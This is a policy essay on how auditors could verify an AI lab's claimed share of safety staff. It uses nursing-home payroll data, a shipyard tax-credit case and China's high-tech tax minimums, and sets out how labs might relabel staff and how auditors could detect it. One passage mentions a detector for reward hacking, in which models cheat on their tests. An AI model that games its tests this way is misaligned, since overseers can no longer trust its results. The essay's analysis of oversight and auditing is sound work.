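
The auditor begins with the monthly payroll of every company the lab controls, plus the invoices of agencies that supply contractors. A staff list prepared for the audit is a poor substitute, because the lab can leave people off it. Leaving people off the payroll would soon prompt complaints from unpaid staff and questions from the tax authorities. Each person gets an identifier that stays the same when they change teams.

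The auditor next compares the organisation chart with the payroll. Every researcher on the payroll should have one place on the chart, and everyone on the chart should appear in the payroll or an agency's invoices. If 12 of the 1,200 names on the chart are missing from the payroll, nine might be agency contractors and three might be former employees whom nobody removed from the chart. Most mismatches will have ordinary explanations like these, but the auditor has to settle them before drawing a sample, because a sample can only find errors among people on the list it is drawn from.

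### What payroll records revealed about nursing homes

American nursing homes have already switched from self-reported staffing figures to payroll records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the homes, used to base its star ratings for staffing on unverified figures that each home reported for the two weeks before an inspection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required payroll-based reporting, and CMS has collected that data since 2016 and used it in the ratings since April 2018. For each employee, homes submit a unique identifier, the type of job, the hours worked each day and whether the person is salaried or on contract, according to *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks*.

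KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* analyzed records from more than 14,000 nursing homes and found that the new staffing figures were lower than those from the old method at seven in ten homes, with an average decrease of 12 percent. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski then studied 15,399 homes over the year to March 2018. They also found that 70 percent had reported more staff than their payrolls supported, with the widest gap at for-profit homes, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*.

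Grabowski gave two reasons in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Homes could no longer choose their own figures, and the old reports covered a period when staffing was abnormally high because an inspection was near. In the daily records, staffing rises around an inspection and returns to normal afterward.

CMS discouraged the comparison, saying that the two methods covered different periods and used different criteria for recording hours. An official of the industry's trade association likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The objection is reasonable for the 12 percent figure, some of which may come from changed definitions, but it doesn't explain the rise around inspections, which appears within the payroll data alone.

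Daily records also revealed gaps that averages had hidden. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of nursing homes had at least one day with no registered nurse at work. An auditor at a lab should likewise check headcount for every month, even if the rule sets a yearly average.

Payroll-based figures can still be wrong. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) criticized CMS's process for checking nurse data in *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026), after calling it robust in an early report. Auditors sampled 100 items from the registered nurses' hours that nursing homes had reported for March 2024. The homes' records did not support the reported hours for 45 items, and the homes supplied no documents for two more. According to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, some homes had reported hours that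 nobody worked or counted meal breaks and training, while others had left out hours that nurses did work.

From the sample, HHS OIG estimated that homes had reported unsupported hours for 42 percent of registered nurses, but that those hours made up only 5 percent of all hours, or about 18 hours a month for each nurse affected. An audit of a lab could produce a similar contrast. The auditor should report both the number of people with errors and the effect on the safety share in full-time equivalents, because if many researchers had small errors in their time records, the first figure would make the lab look dishonest while the share would barely change.

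### The nursing-home minimum that never took effect

In May 2024 CMS set national staffing minimums for nursing homes. Each home would have to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and keep a registered nurse on site around the clock.

Federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck down CMS's minimum staffing standards for long-term care facilities in 2025. The Texas court found that the health department had exceeded its authority. In July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing the standards until the end of September 2034, and CMS, which had never enforced them, then withdrew them with effect from February 2026. In *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), CMS argued that a single minimum ignored differences in local labour supply and residents' needs, and that some rural and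 tribal homes might have closed.

AI labs would also argue, with some justification, that qualified people are scarce, though a company that spends billions on chips is less likely to close than a rural nursing home. The Texas ruling is a more useful warning, because it suggests that a court may not let an agency derive a minimum safety share from a general duty to keep people safe. A legislature that wants a minimum should write the number into the law.

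The payroll reporting lasted longer than the minimum, which is some support for starting with audited reporting before imposing a share. But good data isn't enough to enforce a rule. Homes still have to have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day. PALTmed's *OIG report finds CMS staffing data use falls short* (2025) describes a review which found that CMS flagged only homes with no registered-nurse hours, so a home with three hours a day could break the rule without being flagged.

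### Role definitions and the random sample

Once the list of names is final, the auditor reads the lab's written definition of each research role and decides whether the work it describes counts as safety work under the rule. A definition such as "contributes to safe and reliable model performance" is useless because it fits nearly everyone at the lab. A usable definition states which questions the person works on, what they produce and who assigns their tasks, and gives examples of work that falls outside the role. The auditor should also compare each definition with earlier versions and with the job advertisement, and look more closely if the lab added the word "safety" shortly before the count.

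Labs need a rule for dividing the hours of staff who do both safety and capabilities work. CMS has a similar problem with doctors who run a nursing home and also treat its residents. CMS's *PBJ Policy Manual FAQ* (2018) tells homes to use a reasonable method to calculate the hours, and to report only figures that an auditor can verify from payroll, invoices or a contract. A lab could also choose its own method, provided it did so before the year began and kept to it.

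The auditor then draws 100 names at random from the 600 safety staff. The lab shouldn't see the names until the work starts, and it can't replace someone who is on leave or hard to reach. If the rule also sets a minimum share for senior staff, the auditor draws a separate sample from each grade.

### Testing one person's work

Each sampled person leaves several kinds of record, and all of them can mislead.

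| Record | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | The lab employed the person and charged their pay to a particular team | The charge may stay with the old team for months after the work changes |
| Job description | What the lab says it hired or assigned the person to do | A manager can rewrite it in an afternoon, and people drift away from theirs |
| Project tracker | Which tasks the person took on and finished | People log small tasks and leave out weeks of thinking; a title may flatter the task |
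| Code contributions | What changed, and which system the change went into | Both sides share code, agents write much of it, and research managers may write none |
| Compute logs | Which experiments ran under the person's name, and on which models | Some safety work needs few chips; one engineer may start jobs for a whole team |
| Performance reviews | What the person's manager rewarded | Managers write them to justify pay, and may praise "impact" without saying on what |

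Suppose a lab lists an engineer under model oversight, and both payroll and the job description place the engineer on a safety team. But of the 40 tasks the engineer finished last year, 26 improved a grader that the lab uses to train its next flagship model. The code went into the production training system, and the engineer earned praise in the latest review for shortening training. If the rule counts people by their main work, the auditor would record the safety listing as an error. If it counts full-time equivalents, the other 14 tasks suggest counting the engineer as about 0.35 of a safety position, but the auditor should check that figure in the interview because tasks vary so much in size.

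If the same manager supplied both the payroll entry and the job description, their agreement adds little evidence. A finding is more reliable when it rests on records that different people made for different purposes. Compute logs are useful because engineers keep them to manage chips rather than to satisfy an inspector.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many more sources that auditors could ask a lab for, including approval emails, meeting minutes and signed statements from managers. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote it with dozens of collaborators and is now at AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies. The proposal covers safety and security claims in general rather than headcounts, but much of the evidence would be the same.

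### A shipyard that had estimates instead of records

An American tax case shows how a claim about staff time can fail even when some of it is probably true. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner*, the parent company of an Indiana shipyard claimed a research tax credit for 11 vessels of kinds the yard had never built before. To qualify, the company had to show that for each vessel

research activities that were part of a process of experimentation / all research activities ≥ 80%.

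This has the same form as a safety share. In March 2023, a federal appeals court rejected a shipbuilder's entire claim for research tax credits, in an opinion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Denial of Shipbuilder's Research Credits* (2023).

The company had estimated what percentage of their time its managers, engineers and draftsmen spent on research, and multiplied their wages by those percentages to get $609,276. At trial, an engineering technician said the 60 percent estimate for the lead engineer was reasonable. The courts went through the evidence person by person. The lead engineer had also managed payroll, dealt with clients and prepared bids. One of the owners had received copies of project emails, but none of them showed what he contributed. The other owner may well have done some experimental work, but the record didn't show how much. The draftsmen had mostly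 turned engineers' calculations into drawings. The company also hadn't divided these wages by vessel, so nobody could calculate the fraction for any vessel.

The company argued that the vessels were so new that most of the work on them must have been experimental. The court replied that the test applies to activities, not to the thing being built. Similarly, assigning 30 people at a lab to a project about deception doesn't prove that they all study deception. Some may be building the project's data pipeline, which other teams also use.

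The court wrote that the law "requires us to walk by sight, not by faith", and it wanted better evidence than an estimate, such as documentation of time spent. It did not insist on timesheets, because the regulations accept any records that are usable and detailed enough.

The company also lost because it had claimed entire vessels. Some parts, such as the notch where a tug attaches to the tanker, had gone through several designs and might have qualified, but the records didn't separate work on those parts from the rest. A lab that claims a 60-person team as a block, with no records for individuals, risks having the whole claim rejected even if some of the team would qualify.

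The appeals court sided with the company on one point. The tax court had included the wages for building trial models in the total but refused to count any of them as experimentation. The appeals court held that work included in the total can also count as experimentation if it meets the test. The definition of safety staff needs the same consistency, for example in how it treats engineers who build tools for safety experiments.

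The case has limits as a precedent. A tax credit is a benefit, so the claimant has to prove that it qualifies, whereas a regulator that wants to fine a lab would normally have to prove the violation. The rule would therefore have to state that doubtful cases count as capabilities work, as suggested earlier, and require labs to keep the records.

### Private interviews

Only the researchers can fill the gaps in the documents, so the auditor should interview everyone in the sample, without a manager or company lawyer present. Interviewing all 100 also protects those who contradict the lab's figures, because managers can't identify them from the list of interviewees.

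Auditors interviewing staff should begin with ordinary questions about their work rather than "Do you work on safety?" They might ask what the person did last week, who assigned it, who used the result, and what they would have worked on if the project had ended earlier. The answers can be wrong, because many researchers own shares in the lab and want it to pass, and a few will have grievances. If an interview contradicts the records, the auditor should investigate further before reporting a finding.

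Auditors can also check staffing records in person, for example by turning up unannounced at a safety team's weekly meeting with a copy of the staff list. Stan Hugo did something similar at a nursing home in Ithaca, New York, where he counted the aides on his wife's floor at each visit and compared the number with the official staffing log in the lobby. On one Sunday, KFF Health News reports, he found two aides for 40 residents, half the number implied by the home's published average.

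### From 12 errors to a share of 44 percent

Suppose that 12 of the 100 sampled safety staff turn out to do capabilities work. The auditor assumes that the same fraction of all 600 do. If e is the error rate, then

safety share = 600 × (1 − e) / 1,200.

If e is 12 percent, 72 of the 600 are really capabilities staff, which leaves 528, or 44 percent of the 1,200. The 12 percent is invented, and its match with the average fall in nursing-home staffing is a coincidence.

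Another random sample would probably not contain exactly 12 errors, so the auditor also needs a range. One way to find it is to rule out true error rates that would make 12 errors surprising. If the true rate were 6.4 percent, a sample of 100 would contain 12 or more errors only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 20 percent, the sample would contain 12 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. The rates between those two form the 95 percent range. At 6.4 percent the lab has about 562 safety staff, a share of 47 percent, and at 20 percent it has 480, a share of 40 percent. The true share is therefore very likely between 40 and 47 percent, below the half the lab reported.

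A common shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n),

where n is the sample size. Here that is 12 percent plus or minus 6.4 points, or a safety share of 41 to 47 percent. Both methods treat the sample as a tiny part of a huge population. Since 100 is a sixth of the 600, the real uncertainty is slightly smaller, and a sample of about 270 would halve it.

The range accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement about what counts as safety work. If a stricter auditor rejected eight more people whose work was borderline, the error rate would be 20 percent and the estimated share 40 percent. Two auditors should therefore classify each person separately and publish how often they disagreed.

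The auditor should be equally open about how it treats missing records. Suppose the lab can produce no records for five of the 88 people who otherwise passed. Counting those five as errors lowers the estimate from 44 percent to 41.5 percent, and the auditor can report both figures. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

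The auditor should also look at where the errors are. If 10 of the 12 come from a single team of 60, the lab has probably mislabelled that team, and the auditor can check its other members directly. If the errors are spread evenly across the lab, the role definitions are probably too loose.

The regulator has to decide in advance how to use the range. A lab that claims exactly half will fall below the minimum if the auditor finds even one error among its safety staff and none in the other direction, which seems harsh. A lab could protect itself by staying above the minimum. If the lab in the example had claimed 660 safety staff, or 55 percent, the same 12 errors would give an estimate of 48 percent and a range of 44 to 51 percent. Because half lies inside that range, a fair regulator would ask for a larger sample before imposing a penalty.

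### Why capabilities staff need a sample too

Checking only the 600 safety staff can only lower the lab's figure, because it misses any capabilities staff who may do safety work. If the auditor also samples 100 of the 600 capabilities staff and finds three who do safety work, the projection adds 18 people and raises the safety share to 546 out of 1,200, or 45.5 percent, with a range of about 42 to 49 percent. The share is still below half, but the lab can no longer object that the auditor looked for errors in only one direction.

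Auditors can also use the capabilities sample to check whether the lab follows the separation rule. If someone in the sample spends their days with a safety team, the lab has put them under the wrong managers, even if their work is good.

The auditor also needs to check the other 3,800 employees, because a lab can raise its safety share by leaving capabilities researchers out of the research total. Suppose the auditor samples 100 people from product engineering, operations and other departments and finds that two run capabilities experiments. That projects to 76 more research staff, which would lower the safety share from 45.5 to 42.8 percent. An estimate based on two errors in 100 is very uncertain, so the auditor would do better to treat it as a lead than to add 76 people to the total. The auditor can use compute logs to identify people outside the research division who have been running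 experiments, then examine each case individually.

### Testing whether the teams are separate

Personnel decisions are better evidence of who controls the safety teams than an organisation chart, which shows only who is supposed to report to whom. The auditor can start with pay, using payroll and personnel records to find out who approved each sampled safety researcher's last bonus and salary rise. If an executive responsible for a product launch approved them for 35 researchers in a sample of 100, those 35 are not meaningfully separate from the capabilities teams, whatever the chart shows. The auditor should also read the bonus formula, since a safety manager may be applying one that rewards everyone for launching on time.

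Reassignments are harder to trace, because managers often lend people informally. The personnel system will show permanent transfers and who approved them. To find the informal loans, the auditor can check the project tracker for safety staff who were completing launch tasks in the four weeks before each major release. The interviews should cover this period too, including whether the researcher could have refused the reassignment.

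An auditor can learn the most about a safety team's authority from disputes over releases, but labs may document them badly. The auditor lists every request a safety team made that year for a delay, another test or a change to a model, then finds out who decided and whether they gave a written reason. Suppose management turned down 11 of 14 such requests, and the executive in charge of the launch made the decision each time. Some of those refusals may have been right, but the safety teams plainly had little power. A log with no disputes could mean that everyone agreed, that nobody dared to object or that the arguments took place in conversation, so the auditor would have to ask staff which.

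Measuring movement between teams requires the monthly payroll lists and their fixed identifiers. If 90 people moved between safety and capabilities during the year, and the safety staff numbers 600, the transfer rate is 15 percent. The rate alone proves little, since a lab building up its safety teams will transfer many people into them. The timing and direction of the transfers are more informative. If many people joined the safety teams just before the count and left just after it, the pattern would closely resemble staffing around nursing-home inspections.

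The staff lists have to cover every month, because someone who joined a safety team in March and left in August appears in neither the January nor the December list. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* argues that CMS's turnover figures similarly miss a growing number of short-term workers.

### Who audits, and who pays

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own external auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can shop for a lenient auditor, and that an auditor may soften a finding in the hope of being rehired, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the lab they examine, and they want cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and audit firms.

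Some of these safeguards are hard to apply in a field this small. In other industries, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier labs and charged them all the same fee would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and that firms could take on other kinds of clients.

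People also often move between labs and outside research. One writer of the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, on verifying labs' claims under California law, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has since joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either move affected the report. But banning recent or future lab employees from audits would exclude many of the people who can tell safety research from capabilities research. As one compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent lab staff work on a narrow technical part of an audit under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

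Insurers could hire and pay the auditors instead, or a regulator could assign them and pay them from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The levy has a clear advantage for a staffing audit, because insurers care about losses that lead to claims, and a shortage of alignment researchers might not lead to a claim for years.

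Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests an industry-funded body under government supervision, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Every member company would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors, and labs would lend staff to help write the audit rules. Mark accepts that the industry might capture such a body but argues that any regulation runs that risk. Lent staff would help with technical questions such as how to read compute logs, but they would be a poor choice to decide who counts as safety staff, since each lab would gain from a loose definition.

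### Keeping trade secrets

A staffing audit exposes confidential information as well as the size of each team. Role definitions may describe unannounced research, compute logs could show when the next big model will be ready, and performance reviews contain private information about employees.

Companies already let outsiders see material this sensitive. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study a competitor's confidential records if its members stay out of business decisions that the information could influence. Brundage and colleagues propose adapting such arrangements for AI. Auditors could work at the lab's offices on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks, and different auditors could see different parts of the evidence. In a staffing audit, the person who checks pay wouldn't need to see code. An audit firm with several labs as clients should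 also assign different people to each, since an auditor can't forget one lab's plans while reading another's.

AI could be used to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, which could save a lot of reading. The auditor should choose the model, because a lab that used its own model to summarise its records would in effect be writing part of the audit. The auditor should also check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

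### What it would cost

If checking one person takes an auditor a full day, including the interview, the two samples of 100 take 200 working days. Four auditors could finish in ten weeks, but they would need more time for the payroll, the separation tests and the write-up.

Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, for broader audits of safety and security at four levels of assurance. They estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level, where auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. They estimate $1 million or more for the next level, where auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch sloppiness or a gap between policy and practice. A staffing audit like the one described here would be closest to that second level. Even at $2 million, it would cost less than half a percent of the $420 million a year that the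 hypothetical lab would have to pay 700 extra safety researchers.

An audit at the second level still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Ruling out most concealment would take several auditors with continuous access over years and cost several million dollars a year, which Brundage and colleagues think would be very difficult today. Finding qualified people may be harder than finding the money, since they estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI. However, payroll accountants and employment lawyers can do much of a staffing audit, with AI researchers needed mainly to classify the work.

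### What the auditor reports

Before publication, the lab should see a draft so it can correct factual errors, such as a project the auditor misunderstood. The auditor keeps the final decision and records any objections. The board and the regulator then receive the full report, including team-level results and a list of any records the lab withheld.

The public needs much less information, which can be published without revealing to competitors what a lab is building. A summary for the hypothetical lab could state that the lab reported a safety share of 50 percent, that the auditor estimates 45.5 percent with a range of 42 to 49, and that launch executives approved the pay of about a third of the safety staff. It should also define safety work and state the size of each sample, how often the two auditors disagreed, and who paid for the audit.

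The figures should have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and sooner after a major change. At a lab, a merger of the safety and research departments should trigger an early review, as should the departure of a tenth of the safety staff, which the regulator could detect from monthly payroll totals without visiting the lab.

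Each audit should begin by checking whether the lab corrected the faults found in the previous one. In 2026 HHS OIG had to recommend that CMS's auditor check whether nursing homes had corrected errors from earlier audits. If the hypothetical lab had promised to reclassify 72 people, the next auditor would look up those 72 first, separately from the new random sample.

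## How a company could evade the rule, and how that shows

An audit like this catches mistakes well, but a lab that wants to meet the staffing requirement without doing the work can prepare for it. The temptation is large because the hypothetical lab, starting from 250 safety staff, would have to spend $420 million a year on 700 more or take 350 researchers off capabilities work, whereas renaming 350 jobs costs almost nothing.

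No AI lab has faced a staffing minimum, so none has evaded one. The best evidence comes from China, which cuts taxes for companies that meet minimum shares of research spending and research staff. Economists have estimated how much of the reported research was real.

### China's minimum shares

A Chinese company with high-technology status pays corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of 25. The science ministry, the finance ministry and the tax administration set out the conditions in *科技部 财政部 国家税务总局关于修订印发《高新技术企业认定管理办法》的通知* (2016). At least 10 percent of the company's employees must be science and technology staff. Over three years, its research spending must reach 3 percent of sales if annual sales are above 200 million yuan (roughly $30 million), 4 percent if they are between 50 million and 200 million, and 5 percent if they are lower.

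The working guidelines, *科技部 财政部 国家税务总局关于修订印发《高新技术企业认定管理工作指引》的通知* (2016), define science and technology staff as people who do, manage or directly support research or related technical work, and who actually work at least 183 days. Part-time and temporary workers can count if they reach 183 days. The company averages its headcount at the start and end of each month, then averages the 12 monthly figures.

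The 183-day test is open to interpretation. Slides from 云南省科技厅, the science department of Yunnan province, define the days as calendar days, which makes the threshold half a year. 183 working days would be nearly three-quarters of a 250-day working year. The slides also include everyone with an employment contract in the total headcount, however few days they worked. Under this test, the 60 safety fellows who spend four months at the hypothetical lab would not count as safety staff, and if they had contracts, they would slightly lower the lab's safety share.

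An applicant submits a list of its science and technology staff and their posts, three years of tax returns, and an audit of its research spending by an outside firm of its choice. Local officials draw at least five experts at random to review the application, and may visit the company. The status lasts three years. During that time, the company must report its staff and spending annually, and any merger or split within three months. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Notice on high-tech enterprise accreditation and management in 2026* (2026) adds a check against tax data, and companies must explain any differences.

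### How economists detected relabelling

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the spending minimum using tax records from 2008 to 2011, which covered about 300,000 manufacturers a year. The thresholds were then 3, 4 and 6 percent, depending on a firm's sales. Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold for their size, a pattern economists call bunching. Without a tax cut at those points, the number of firms should change smoothly from one level of spending to the next. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms had other tax breaks and did not bunch. After a reform removed those breaks, they began to bunch at 3 percent.

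A company at 2.5 percent might really spend more on research to get the tax cut, so bunching doesn't prove that firms cheated. Better evidence came from administrative expenses, where Chinese companies record research along with office salaries and business travel. If a company relabels some of its office costs as research, its remaining administrative expenses fall. Chen and colleagues found a sudden drop in those remaining expenses at each threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

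Part of this drop could be innocent, since the tax cut may have led some firms to keep better track of research costs they already had. The firms on either side of a threshold also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm chooses how much to spend on research and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data on large firms. They estimated that firms relabelled 24.2 percent of reported research spending on average, with one firm in ten relabelling less than 4.3 percent and one in ten more than 42.3 percent. But actual research spending also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median firm that responded to the tax cut.

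The 24.2 percent is a share of all the research these firms reported. Relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase. For example, a company with sales of 1 billion yuan might report exactly 30 million yuan of research. If 24.2 percent of that is relabelled, its real research is 22.7 million. If that is 16.4 percent more than before, it used to spend 19.5 million. Its reported research has therefore risen by 10.5 million yuan, but only 3.2 million of the rise is real. By this rough calculation, which combines an average with a median, about 70 percent of the increase was relabelling.

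### What carries over to AI labs

An inspector can apply the same idea to a lab by looking at the teams that supposedly lost people. If 350 researchers left capabilities work, the capabilities teams should run fewer experiments or change less code, unless more AI agents or chips made up for the loss. If neither falls and the lab has no such explanation, the inspector should check what those 350 people now do.

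The statistical method won't work here because there are too few frontier labs. Four labs that each reported 51 percent would look suspicious, but honest labs might also stop just above the minimum. But with so few labs, a regulator can examine each one closely. Four audits at $2 million each would cost $8 million a year. China had more than 500,000 high-technology companies in 2024, far too many to examine this way.

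The 24.2 percent is also a poor forecast for labs because it measures spending, while the rule for labs would cover staffing. Chen and colleagues note that tax authorities find it hard to verify the make-up of a company's staff. The tax scholar Tian Binbin told the business outlet Yicai that some companies had mixed outsourced and part-time workers into their research teams to reach the staff minimum (陈, 2026, *超6600家企业被取消高新技术企业资格，释放什么信号*).

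Relabelling might be more common under a binding rule than under China's tax cut, which companies can choose not to apply for. About half the large firms that could have responded to the tax cut in 2011 did not. In the model, firms with the poorest research opportunities relabelled the most. A lab with few good safety projects would have to comply with a binding rule anyway, and might also relabel.

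A large false increase would also be harder to hide than a small one. Chen and colleagues found that firms could overstate their research slightly at little cost, but that the cost rose steeply as the overstatement grew. If the hypothetical lab went from 250 to 600 safety staff only by renaming people, 58 percent of its reported safety staff would be falsely labeled. But if the rule began by requiring a quarter, the lab would need to rename only 50 people, or 17 percent of the 300 it reported. A phase-in therefore makes each step easier to fake. To counter this, the inspector should compare each year's staff list with both the previous year's and the last one from before the rule.

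### Six ways to meet the number

| What the lab does | What an inspector would see | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Renames capabilities teams | The same managers, code and experiments under a new team name | Count reclassified staff only after an auditor has checked their work |
| Hires beginners to fill the quota | Safety's share of pay far below its share of staff | Set a minimum for each pay grade and for total research pay |
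| Moves capabilities researchers to an affiliate or contractor | A jump in payments for outside research; former employees who still use the lab's computers | Count everyone whose research the lab directs, whoever employs them |
| Adds safety staff just before the count | Many arrivals before the date and departures after it | Use a yearly average |
| Gives safety staff product work | Product managers who assign their tasks | Limit how much product safety counts |
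| Denies safety staff chips or models | Long waits for chips; experiments on outdated models | Guarantee computing power and prompt access to new models |

A company can also relabel single projects. Ren and colleagues complained of something similar, that researchers present capability gains as safety gains. An inspector can compare a project's current description with the one the lab used to approve its budget before the rule existed. If the description has changed but the team still produces training improvements for the same model, the new description is probably wrong. A change of wording alone isn't proof, because the team's goals may have changed too.

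Unless the rule forbids it, the lab can legally hire beginners, who are much cheaper than experienced people. Paying its 700 new hires $200,000 each instead of $600,000 would save $280 million a year. Safety would then have half the research staff but only 23 percent of research pay, assuming other salaries stayed the same. A low share of pay can have an innocent cause, such as a large training programme, so the auditor should check whether the beginners have experienced supervisors and whether they stay.

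The lab could reach half without hiring anyone for safety by transferring 700 of its 950 capabilities researchers to a contractor, which would leave 250 people on each side. The earlier counting rule would still include those 700, because it covers everyone whose research the lab's management directs. If the lab claimed that the contractor now chose its own projects, the inspector could test that by asking who approves the contractor's experiments and which models they run on. A duty to report reorganisations within three months, as in China, would give the inspector time to ask before the next count.

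Under China's averaging method, a lab would gain little from transferring staff late in the year. Suppose a lab with 250 safety staff moves another 350 people into safety early in December and back in January. A count on 31 December would show 600 safety staff, a share of 50 percent. The Chinese formula averages the 250 at the start of December and the 600 at the end, which gives 425 for the month. The average of the twelve monthly figures is 265, a share of 22 percent.

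Product work is harder to rule out, because some of it protects users. A lab might list a researcher's job as safety when they spend the year making a chatbot refuse fewer harmless questions, which customers like. The rule could cap immediate product safety at a quarter of the safety staff who count. If the lab had 300 people on longer-term safety research and 300 on product safety, it could count only 100 of the second group. Its safety share would be 400 out of 1,200, or a third.

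A lab can also hire 600 capable safety staff and give them too few chips. Former staff of OpenAI's Superalignment team said the company turned down their requests for computing power. The inspector could compare how long safety and capabilities researchers wait for chips, and how often the lab turns down each group's requests. The inspector should also check when each group gets access to new models, because safety staff who first see a model three months after capabilities staff may not finish their work before its release. The rule could require access within, say, a week of the model's first internal use.

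A careful lab would use several of these methods at once and keep each one small. Suppose it relabels 60 capabilities researchers as safety staff, hires 100 beginners for safety and moves 150 capabilities researchers to a contractor. It reports 410 safety staff out of 1,150, or 36 percent, which would meet a minimum of a third. If the 60 are counted as capabilities staff and the 150 are added back to the total, the share is 27 percent, even with the beginners counted as safety staff. An auditor might excuse each change separately, so the report should also give their combined effect.

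### How the rule could harm an honest lab

A lab that intends to comply may still respond in ways that make its models less safe. Suppose 20 of its researchers build a detector for reward hacking, in which models cheat on their tests, and the regulator treats doubtful projects as capabilities work. If the lab moves those researchers to a project that clearly counts as safety work, its safety share rises by 1.7 percentage points, but nobody is left to catch the cheating.

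In 陈 (2026), *北京税务建言完善高新技术企业认定、考核标准*, a research team from Beijing's tax office describes a similar problem, warning that rigid targets for research spending and patents can set off a race to meet them. The team cites studies in which companies chose easy innovations that met the policy's criteria over riskier, more substantial ones. It also criticises tax breaks for chipmakers that depend on how narrow a chip's circuit lines are. Newer materials such as silicon carbide are valuable for other reasons, including how well they handle heat and high voltage. A fixed list of safety topics could similarly exclude new kinds of safety research.

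The separation requirement could do more damage if auditors treated any work on a training run as capabilities work, because a cautious company lawyer would then tell safety researchers to stay away from training. Those researchers could no longer do work like Korbak's investigation of the Astra models, or try a fix before the lab had spent months training a model. The rule should therefore state explicitly that safety staff may take part in training runs and still count as safety staff.

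A lab could also ask the regulator to rule on how a borderline project would be classified before starting it. The regulator might have 30 days to answer, and the ruling would hold unless the work changed. This would take staff time, and some labs would word their descriptions carefully to see what they could get approved. It would still be better than having researchers drop useful work because they can't predict how an auditor will classify it two years later.

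Some labs will miss the minimum by accident. If 30 of the 600 safety staff resigned, the share would fall to 570 out of 1,170, or 48.7 percent. Transferring 15 people to safety would correct that, but a hasty transfer might move people unsuited to the work. Ge Yuyu, an accounting scholar in Shanghai, suggested to Yicai that China should show some tolerance towards companies that fall short unintentionally, for example because sales grew faster than research. A staffing rule could give a lab six months to fill vacancies, as long as it reported the shortfall itself.

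### Penalties, inspections and published figures

China's experience suggests that a penalty is weak if it mostly takes back what the company gained. A company that loses its status repays the tax it saved, plus a late fee of 0.05 percent a day, or about 18 percent a year. If officials catch it after two years, it pays about 1.37 yuan for every yuan it saved. Cheating would then be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above 73 percent, leaving aside lost grants and bad publicity. The 2016 guidelines also let a company reapply the year after it loses its status, whereas the earlier rules could exclude it for five years.

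The sums owed can still be large. *高新技术企业税收优惠监管趋严* (陈, 2026) reports that two coal-mining subsidiaries of one listed company owed about 336 million yuan in back taxes and late fees after wrongly using the high-technology tax rate. But enforcement often comes late. In July 2026, Beijing officials revoked the fashion company Lancy's high-technology status for 2023 to 2025 (黄, 2026, *朗姿股份“高新”资格突遭取消，部分A股公司曾因此事项大额补税*). An AI lab could train several generations of models in that time, and a later fine would not make those models safer.

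Raising the fine for a low safety share also gives labs more reason to report a false number. When Chen and colleagues simulated a larger tax cut, real research increased, but so did the relabelled share. A staffing rule should therefore punish a false report more heavily than a shortfall the lab admits. It might charge $2 million for each missing safety researcher if the lab reports the gap, and $4 million if an auditor finds that the lab hid it. The hypothetical lab, 350 people short, would owe $700 million if it reported the gap and $1.4 billion if it was caught hiding it. If the chance of detection was above 30 percent, hiding the gap would cost more on average than spending $420 million on hiring.

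Charging a lab for each person it is short also avoids a large penalty for falling just below half. Chen and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing threshold can work better than a gradual tax credit when relabelling is common, because fewer firms qualify and officials can watch each one more closely. A regulator with only a few labs to watch would gain little from narrowing the group.

Random inspections work only if they cover enough companies. In 2024, Fujian province's science department checked audit reports from ten high-technology companies and found no falsification (福建省科技厅, 2024). But even if one company in ten had cheated, a random sample of ten would have included no cheaters about 35 percent of the time. A more targeted investigation worked better in Beijing, where prosecutors who suspected false audit reports had forensic accountants examine the companies' files. Officials then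 revoked the high-technology status of 35 companies and recovered more than 23 million yuan, according to 陈 (2026), in *多家上市公司被取消高新技术企业资格*.

With so few labs, the regulator can inspect each one every year on a random date. A lab that staffed its safety teams properly for only one month a year would fail an unannounced count 11 times out of 12. Inspectors could also see whether people sit with the teams they are officially listed on, though remote work makes this check less reliable.

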